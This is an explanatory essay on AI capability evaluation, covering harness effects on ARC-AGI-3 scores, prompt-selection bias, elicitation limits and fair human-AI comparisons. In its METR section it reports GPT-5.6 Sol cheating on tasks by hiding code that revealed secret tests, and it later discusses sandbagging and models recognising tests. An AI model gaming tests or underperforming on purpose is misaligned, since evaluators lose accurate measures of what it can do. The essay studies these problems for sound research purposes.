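ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and what counts as winning. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than only counting the games won. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that Astra's best scores on the benchmark's semi-private set of games were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

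The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. A person playing under these rules would have a notebook but no memory of what they had been thinking before their last move. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces it with a summary.

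ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
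| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in this harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. In the Standard harness, effort mattered a lot, but more effort did not always raise the score. A test of only the two lowest settings would have suggested that reasoning makes Astra worse.

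The better scores didn't come from more computation either. ARC Prize found that, across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. Presumably a model that remembers how a game works doesn't have to keep working it out.

ARC Prize didn't report how much each of the two features contributed. If Astra does little private reasoning when set to no reasoning effort, there is little of it to preserve, so compaction may account for most of the improvement at that setting. Running the games with one feature at a time would show how much each contributes.

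OpenAI had complained about the harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

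ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve the games, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to work under these conditions. OpenAI recommends its own settings because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products.

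A customer of OpenAI will learn more from the Provider Adapter score, while the Standard score is safer for comparing companies. But identical conditions can affect models differently. If one company trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains its models to write thorough notes, the Standard harness favours the second. OpenAI's argument therefore has some force, even though the company benefits from the settings it recommends. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both harnesses.

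Readers may mistakenly compare scores from the two harnesses. TNW, which made this mistake in its own launch coverage, reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter but 62.7% in the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%. Of the roughly 92-point difference, about 55 points separate the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter.

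Outside developers have obtained an even wider range of results on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists entries from May 2026 with scores of 5.2%, 38.1% and 63.1%, though these may also reflect different models. In August, Bedi (2026) announced in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent using GPT-5.6 had achieved a perfect score. The result was reported by the software vendor itself, although Bedi says an official scorecard verified it. His agents learn from one another's notes, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. A player with a manual no longer has to explore an unfamiliar game, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

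A higher score doesn't always mean better elicitation of the same ability. ARC Prize also tried a harness in which Astra could run code, and the model built itself tools such as a maze solver. These tools change what the score measures, as GPT-4's code did in the dispute over letter-string analogies, and ARC Prize treats the score as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Three estimates from the same runs

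A score also depends on the rules for marking answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

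In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR's estimate depended on what it did with such attempts:

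| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 involve cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40/70, or 57%, if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. Because the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, the first rule puts it below the length of these tasks and the other two put it above. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so estimates of 71 or 270 hours are extrapolations far beyond the tasks the model was tested on.

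None of the three rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheats is satisfactory. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have been able to. Discarding them works only if the tasks the model cheats on are otherwise like the rest, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets around the scoring, which is worth knowing but is a different ability from solving the task.

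METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also suspects that how prompts and instructions are worded affects how often models cheat. An evaluator could test this by repeating the tasks with instructions that clearly state what the model may not do. If Sol then solved the long tasks without cheating, counting its earlier attempts as failures would have underestimated its ability.

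### The best of twenty prompts

Taking the maximum over many conditions has a cost, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of 20 prompts, and an evaluator tests each prompt on 100 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores will lie on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

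60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The evaluator would report 69% and credit the highest-scoring prompt with a nine-point gain, even though all the prompts are equally good. If she tried only one prompt on a second model with the same true accuracy, the first model would appear better. With 1,000 items per prompt, the expected best score would fall to about 63%. It would also be lower if she used the same 100 items for every prompt, since items that are easy with one prompt tend to be easy with the others.

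Usually some prompts really are better than others. If the true accuracies of the 20 prompts vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 4.9²), or about 7. The best score will then be around 73%. Real differences between prompts account for about half of the variance in scores (25/49), so the true accuracy of the winning prompt will be about 60 + 13 × 0.51, or 67%. About seven points of the 13-point gain therefore come from choosing a better prompt, and the other six come from luck.

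The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The winning prompt would then average 60% on the new items in the first example and 67% in the second. Under METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines, evaluators improve their prompts and harness on a development suite and take the final score from a separate test suite. This works only as long as nobody uses the test suite to make choices. If an evaluator changes the prompt after a disappointing result and tests again, they have begun to select on the test items too.

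Splitting the items into one set for choosing a prompt and another for testing it doesn't help if both sets share the same weakness. For example, a prompt for false-belief stories might advise that people are often mistaken about where things are. If neither set includes characters with true beliefs, this advice would raise scores on both by encouraging the model to assume that every character is mistaken. The evaluator would see the prompt succeed on the second set and have no sign that the model was using a shortcut.

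### What academic papers leave out

Readers can make these corrections only if they know what an evaluator did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often academic papers report this. They narrowed over 112,000 search results to 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract the details and compared some of its judgments with those of human readers.

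Of 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, only 111 (21.2%) stated in the full text whether reasoning was on. Switching reasoning on or off can make the same test quite different for a model like o1-preview or Astra. Most papers (71.9%) described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools mentioned whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

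Many papers also tested models that were no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of testing. That is a considerable lag, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the index. But its size is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers for which the researchers had the full text gave a test date. For the rest, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The 746 papers with a known test date and a score for the model still showed a lag, but the median was only 3.52 points.

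An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless contained conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. The models in papers with negative conclusions were no more out of date than those in papers with positive ones, so the audit doesn't support the idea that old models are responsible for many of the negative findings. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation.

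Several small omissions could still combine to produce a large error. If nine features of a test each reduced the score by 10%, independently of the others, the model would get 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the score it would get under better conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by reducing a score of 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. They estimated six of the steps from related comparisons. The other three come from direct measurements, but these also involve a change of model. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 9.9% is an estimate.

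### Abilities that prompts miss

Some models perform badly with every prompt an evaluator tries. The evaluator can then look for the ability by fine-tuning the model on solved examples and testing it on new items. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, treats fine-tuning as limited evidence that elicitation was adequate.

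The amount of training needed is evidence of whether a model already had the skill. If the *CogBattery* models learned to reverse lists of digits after 50 examples, they probably already had most of the skill and lacked a link between it and the instruction. If they needed 100,000 examples, the training might well have taught them the skill from scratch. The evaluator should also test them on longer lists, in case they have only memorised the short ones. As a control, she could give the same training to a model with random parameters, which should learn more slowly if the *CogBattery* models already had most of the skill.

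Whether training uncovered an ability or created it matters for a scientific claim about what a model has learned, but less for a safety assessment. If a criminal could afford the same training, the developer has to worry about the result either way.

An evaluator can also test her methods on a model with a known hidden ability. A colleague trains a model to do a task well when the prompt contains a secret phrase and badly otherwise, then gives her the model without revealing the phrase. Suppose the model scores 80% with the phrase and 30% without it, and the evaluator gets it to 70%. She has recovered (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 80%, of the hidden performance. If she reaches only 35%, her failure to find an ability in other models is little evidence that they lack it. Success is harder to interpret, because an artificially hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that a model fails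 to show for other reasons.

### Models that recognise tests

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it might have learned that developers restrict models that do well on tests of dangerous skills. Better prompts might not help, since the model could understand them and still give wrong answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers is more promising because it directly trains the behaviour the model is holding back. *Safety case template for frontier AI* lists sandbagging as a way elicitation can fail, but treats it as less important when the only concern is human misuse.

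Newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which a model must do to underperform only on tests. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi reads Google's safety report on that model as showing much more awareness of evaluations than before, and conflicting evidence on whether that awareness affects the results.

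A model that recognises a test won't necessarily fail it on purpose. Claude recognised one of de Haan and colleagues' altered stories as a false-belief task and still got it wrong, apparently unintentionally. An evaluator can look for both test recognition and deliberate failure by writing the same item as an exam question and as an ordinary request. A difference between the scores would show that the appearance of a test matters. The model's written reasoning might help explain why, though a model that was good at hiding its ability might also leave the reason out.

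### How much elicitation is enough?

Current guidance covers how to elicit an ability in much more detail than when to stop. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and avoid leaking test items into the material used to improve the model's performance. They should also fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, try all the prompting techniques that might help, and report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI cites research finding that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

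Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators try to estimate the score a model could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR's guide to autonomy evaluations also describes research on the effects of elicitation, which evaluators can use to make very rough estimates of how a model would perform with more elicitation. AISI suggests considering what different kinds of attacker could achieve, given their technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

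This gives evaluators only a vague target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers approved of the principle but wanted the developer to specify those resources and how much computation it would spend on fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Google DeepMind thinks that making more effort than any likely attacker is probably too cautious and not a good use of time, but it leaves the right amount as an open question.

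When more of one kind of effort no longer raises a score much, the evaluator still has to try other kinds, because stopping there risks underestimating the system. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 16.2 points from medium to high effort, by 4.5 from high to extra high and by 3.4 from extra high to maximum. Someone who varied only the effort level could reasonably have concluded that Astra was approaching its limit in the low or middle sixties, but changing the harness added another 37 points.

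It makes more sense to fix a budget for elicitation in advance and leave a margin for what it may have missed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends conservative thresholds, so that a developer acts before a model's measured score reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. It also calls for independent reviewers to see a record of the elicitation, with transcripts of individual runs. They could then notice, for instance, that a model had failed half the tasks because a tool kept crashing.

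### What to report

A report should first describe the conditions in enough detail for someone else to recreate them. It should list the exact model version, the date, the full prompts with any worked examples, the reasoning and sampling settings, the harness and the tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for this. The report should also explain how the evaluator marked unusual cases, such as cheating or answers that ran into a token limit, and give the results under other reasonable rules if they would be very different. METR did this for Sol, which let readers see how much the 11.3-hour figure depended on the marking rules.

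Evaluators should also report how much effort they put into elicitation. A score of 80% with the first prompt is a different finding from 80% after five engineers worked on it for two weeks, especially if another model in the comparison got only an afternoon. Evaluators should state how many prompts and harnesses they tried, including the ones that failed, and how much computation and staff time they used. If they chose the best prompt, they should say which test items they used to choose it.

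The scores for the other prompts are also useful, because an average of 70% over ten prompts could mean that every prompt produced about 70%, or that half produced 95% and half 45%. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that even the ranking of models on mathematical problems can change with the prompt format, random seed or hardware. Repeating each condition with several seeds would show how much of the variation between prompts is noise.

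Finally, the evaluator should report scores at several levels of computation, because the ranking of two models may depend on the level. Suppose one model gets 70% of problems right with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 10,000, while another gets 55% and 85%. If the evaluator reported only one score for each model, the ranking would depend on the token limit, which may have been chosen to save money.

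## What makes a comparison between an AI system and people fair?

People's scores also depend on how a test is given. Before an experiment, psychologists usually explain the task, let participants practise and tell them when they make a mistake. If a model takes the same test with none of this help, a gap between the scores may come from the preparation more than from a difference in ability. This seems to have happened in a dispute about grammar.

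### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" belongs to "keys" and "holds" belongs to "man", so one pair sits inside the other. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this ability in 61 Italian psychology students and a recurrent network trained on Italian text.

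The students read 540 sentences in two sessions of about 45 minutes. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the students judged whether each sentence contained a mistake. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every answer the screen showed either "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). The network got no instructions, practice or feedback. The researchers gave it the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the next verb.

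On the hardest sentences, the network got the form of the inner verb wrong more often than right, and the students only just beat chance (p = 0.028). In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) found a similar failure in four sizes of GPT-2, an early family of transformers from OpenAI. These models made almost no mistakes when the inner verb came directly after its subject, but all four fell below chance in one condition when three words, such as "near the cabinet", separated the two. The human results came from the earlier experiment, so the people had read Italian and the models English.

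In 2023, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the human participants had been trained for the task and the models hadn't. When he put several example sentences before each test sentence, DeepMind's Chinchilla did better than the participants even in the hardest conditions, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024). With examples, models also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the participants had read, according to Millière and Rathkopf.

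Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the improvement might have come from the model rather than the examples. But GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, and Millière notes that it did no better than chance in the same difficult condition. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that, even after their practice sentences, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. The original comparison had compared practised people with unpractised models. People and models both do badly when they are new to the task and well after some preparation.

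The examples may have taught Chinchilla the grammar on the spot. An evaluator can guard against this by using examples without nesting, which show what the task is but not how to solve the hard cases. The students may also have learned the grammar during the study, since they got feedback on hundreds of sentences.

The examples don't remove every difference between the original experiments. The students looked for mistakes, while the networks predicted a verb, and chance means something different in the two tasks. A third of the students' sentences were acceptable, a third had a verb in the wrong number and a third were fillers, which could contain other mistakes. If all the fillers contained mistakes, a student who noticed nothing could guess "incorrect" two-thirds of the time, miss only a third of the wrong verbs and appear to beat a chance level of 50%. The feedback could have taught students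 to guess this way. Lakretz and colleagues report errors on acceptable sentences separately, which helps readers look for such a bias, but even a small bias could undermine a result as marginal as p = 0.028.

### Identical and equivalent conditions

According to van Duijn and colleagues, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. For Millière, this means matching the conditions and allowing for each test-taker's particular constraints. These two demands can conflict, because identical conditions may be much harder for one side. The Italian students had to keep their left index finger on the X key and their right on the M key, an instruction that makes sense for people but not for a network.

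Test conditions are equivalent if each test-taker faces about the same obstacles unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. Practice sentences for people and examples in a model's prompt look different, but both show the test-taker what kind of answer to give. By contrast, showing each word for a quarter of a second makes the task harder for a person but not for a transformer, which can still access every earlier word.

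Even researchers who ask for the same conditions have to accept some equivalents. In their Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues accept one for reading. They think a generally intelligent system should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page, although they admit that the task is easier for the model in one respect, because it receives tokens and doesn't have to pick out letters and words in an image.

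Whether test conditions are equivalent is a matter of judgment, so the evaluator should explain why each obstacle she removes isn't part of the ability being tested. She can also test some people under the model's conditions, with only the text of the prompt and no practice. If they fail too, the prompt is probably the problem.

An evaluator also shouldn't build a test around the human way of doing a task, because there may be others. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) looked at visual reasoning tasks that seemed to require feedback, in which later stages of processing send information back to earlier ones. They found that feedback might not be necessary.

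### Testing a model or a whole system

Most people now use language models as part of larger systems, with stored notes, search and other tools. The evaluator has to decide whether to compare a person with the model alone or with the whole system. The choice can change the result, as van Duijn and colleagues show with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

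The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that if a person reliably consults a notebook, it can play the same role as biological memory and should then count as part of that person's mind. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the storage in an AI system's harness to such a notebook. If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing a system without that storage is like testing a person after removing some of their memory.

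Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system. Their framework, published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic ones.

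The evaluation has three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check them and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma, so that it includes a wide range of people who have the knowledge that much real-world work requires. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty, which gives a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

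The framework is still mostly a plan, and the paper shows profiles only for three hypothetical systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they named five faculties that most lacked good tests (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

One of the hypothetical systems beats the median person in all ten faculties, which few people would do. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every faculty. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed normal curves, only one person in 11 would be. A system that falls below the median in one faculty has a weakness worth knowing about, but with that correlation about nine people in ten would also fall below the median in at least one faculty.

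### What testing the whole system costs

Burnell and colleagues give practical reasons for testing the whole system. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Users also couldn't judge how the product performs from a result for the bare model.

Burnell and colleagues concede that the approach makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. They also concede that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches.

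This second concession is awkward for a framework that is supposed to judge what a system accomplishes and ignore how. By that standard, a system that looks up the date of a battle has produced the date. One way to resolve this is to ask where the information came from. It is reasonable to count a note that the system wrote last week as memory, because it preserves something the system came across itself, but not an encyclopedia entry that it has never seen before.

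Burnell and colleagues propose that people should "at the very least" get the same tools as the AI system. This prevents a lopsided comparison, but the quiz still doesn't test memory. If both sides can search, nearly everyone will find the date of the battle, and the scores will mostly reflect speed and patience. Barring search for both sides keeps the quiz a test of stored knowledge, but the result is a poor guide to the product's usefulness because its users would normally have search. The ban may also be hard to enforce if the company doesn't say which tools run in the background.

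Access to a tool is also different from being able to use it. A code interpreter greatly helps a model that has learned to program but barely helps most adults with a high-school education, so giving it to both hardly makes their conditions equivalent. An evaluator could recruit programmers, although the human baseline would then apply only to programmers, or choose a tool that anyone can learn in ten minutes.

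Someone who wants to know what a model has learned should bar outside information for both the model and the people, but someone choosing between a system and an employee should let both use what they would have at work. Tests of learning can also use material that search can't find, so that internet access does little harm. For example, an evaluator could write the history of an invented town, present it on Monday and ask about it on Friday.

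### "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a stricter view of such help. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. They adapted ten broad abilities for AI and made each worth 10% of the total score.

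| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

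These scores stop at a model from August 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its figures for a frontier model from the same table.

Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities because a system may get through a general task with "compensatory strategies", which use a strength in one ability to mask a weakness in another. The clearest case is the score of zero for long-term memory storage. A model that can't permanently learn anything from a conversation may still seem to remember it, because the software puts the conversation back into a very long context window.

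Whether a context window counts as memory makes little difference until the window is full. Suppose an assistant has a window of a million tokens and its work produces 20,000 tokens a day. For 50 days it can reread everything, so it would appear to have an excellent memory on a test that lasts an afternoon. After that, the window can no longer hold everything. An evaluator could correct the assistant on the first day and check on day 100 whether it still follows the correction. If it does, perhaps because it keeps good notes, the system has a memory that works for this purpose, even if the model inside it has learned nothing. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give the system credit. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason to report the model's weakness anyway, because notes may not help with things that are hard to write down, such as a skill that improves with practice.

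The total score partly undoes the benefit of separate tests because it is a sum, so a strength in mathematics can make up for a weakness in memory. A system that could never store anything new could still reach 90%. The total also depends on how much weight each ability gets. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%.

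*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that, although the theory of human abilities is independent of any debate about AI, someone had to choose the weights and adapt the tests, and those choices need disclosure. The definition also doesn't state whether doing a task when prompted is enough. Someone also had to choose which abilities to include, and the list omits six physical or sensory abilities that a standard human list includes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

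The most serious obstacle to a fair comparison is that the paper has no human baseline. It specifies tasks that anyone can apply by hand, and a score of 100% represents what the researchers expect of a well-educated adult. Many well-educated adults would have to guess at the sample questions on the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Burnell and colleagues also argue that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. Even with a good baseline, it would still be an open question whether the tests measure the same abilities in AI systems as in people (measurement invariance), because the underlying theory comes from people's scores.

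### Which people, and under what conditions?

A human baseline is the scores of a described sample of people on the same test. The description matters because the same model score can look good next to one sample and bad next to another. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If adults in general average 55%, the model beats about 69% of them. If adults with an upper secondary education average 60%, it beats half of them, and if university graduates average 65%, it beats about 31%.

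*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests related to chemical and biological risks. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part in any human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

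Under the standard, developers should also give a reason if they summarize the human score differently from the model's. This exposes a common trick, in which a developer counts the best of a model's attempts at each question, for example the best of ten, but compares the result with the average person's single attempt. The best person in the sample isn't the right comparison either, because that person's score is partly luck.

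The size of the human sample limits how precisely an evaluator can place a model among people. With 100 participants and a model near the middle of the human range, the standard error of the model's percentile rank is 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)), so "better than 50% of people" could mean 40% or 60%. Placing a model near the top of the range takes even more participants, because a sample of 100 includes only about one person from the top 1%.

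Motivation is also a problem. The Italian students took part for course credit and judged 540 sentences. Even on easy sentences they made more errors than the network, which Lakretz and colleagues attribute to factors such as lapses of attention. Someone who would otherwise score 95% but stops paying attention and guesses on 10% of the sentences will score 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5% on average. These lapses are an auxiliary factor when the question is about human grammar, and a bonus for correct answers might reduce them, but an evaluator comparing the system with people who will do the work for eight hours a day needs to know about them.

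Researchers often exclude participants who fail an attention check. Suppose 80 attentive people average 90% and 20 inattentive ones average 50%. The full sample averages 82%, so a model that scores 85% beats the full sample but loses to the attentive people. The evaluator should fix the exclusion rule before seeing any results and report both averages. To be consistent, if she drops people who misunderstood the instructions, she should not count a model's badly formatted answers as errors. Some online participants may also paste the questions into a chatbot, in which case the human baseline partly measures an AI.

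Time limits need the same care. The students had a second and a half to answer at the end of each sentence, which made it hard for them to go back over the sentence. A limit in seconds means little for a model, whose speed depends on the hardware. Forbidding written reasoning is a closer equivalent if the test is meant to measure quick judgments. Otherwise, people should get enough time for most of them to finish. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed across all the faculties but treat it as separate from them, partly because it depends on hardware and networks.

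### A worked test plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare an AI system with people at planning. She writes 80 new puzzles about scheduling eight events in a village hall over a week. For instance, the choir can't meet on the same day as the drummers, and the caretaker is away on Tuesday. She also builds a checker that lists the rules a draft timetable breaks. Anyone can learn to use it in a few minutes, and a model can call it from a harness.

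She recruits 400 adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportions that match the population, and randomly assigns half of them to work with the checker. Random assignment matters because people who did the puzzles first without the checker and then with it would also improve through practice. Each person gets ten of the puzzles, so 25 people in each group attempt each puzzle. She pays everyone a fixed amount plus a bonus for every correct timetable. She uses a pilot study to set a time limit that lets nearly everyone finish.

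Everyone reads the same instructions, two worked examples and five practice puzzles with their solutions. The model gets all of this in its prompt. People may use pencil and paper and the model may write out its reasoning, because this is a test of planning and not of memory. She turns off the model's other tools and checks the records of its runs to make sure that they stayed off. The model then does all 80 puzzles five times on its own and five times with the checker. These are the invented results:

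| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 75% |
| AI | 70% | 78% |

In the first comparison, the model alone scores 15 points higher than people without the checker. With only 80 puzzles, the standard error of this difference is about 5 points, so the lead is probably real. It supports the claim that the model is better than these people at solving such puzzles unaided.

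With the checker, the system leads people by only 3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Repeating the runs wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of puzzles. Halving it would take about 320 puzzles. Until a test that size is run, a village hall that already has a checker has no good reason to expect better timetables from the AI, though it might get them faster.

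The third comparison is between people with and without the checker. The checker raises people's scores by 20 points and the model's by 8. Perhaps people often overlook broken rules, while the model has already checked for most of them in its written reasoning. The evaluator could test this by counting the broken rules in each group's wrong timetables.

She should publish all four numbers, because the largest gap in the table comes from the least fair comparison. The AI with the checker beats people without it by 23 points, but people would have gained 20 of those points by using the checker themselves.

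If the vendor lets the system write and run code, the evaluator can test that as a separate condition. The system might then write a program that solves every puzzle, which would be useful to a customer but would show programming ability rather than the ability to solve the puzzles directly. The matching human group would be people who can program, with the same software and enough time to use it.

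## Can a test be built that works for many kinds of system?

The evaluator with the village-hall puzzles learned how one AI system compares with people on one kind of task. Her scores would be little help in predicting how well it would plan hospital shifts, because they don't show how much harder that task is or in what way. A test for many kinds of system needs a way to use results on familiar tasks to predict performance on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

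Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April. Most of the method had appeared a year earlier in a preprint with the same title (Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rate each question by how much of each ability it demands, and use a model's right and wrong answers to estimate how much of each ability the model has. Comparing the model's abilities with the demands of a new question should then show how the model will do on it.

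### Rating questions by what they demand

The ratings come from 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for scoring a question from 0 (it doesn't need the ability at all) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science or everyday life. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, and volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

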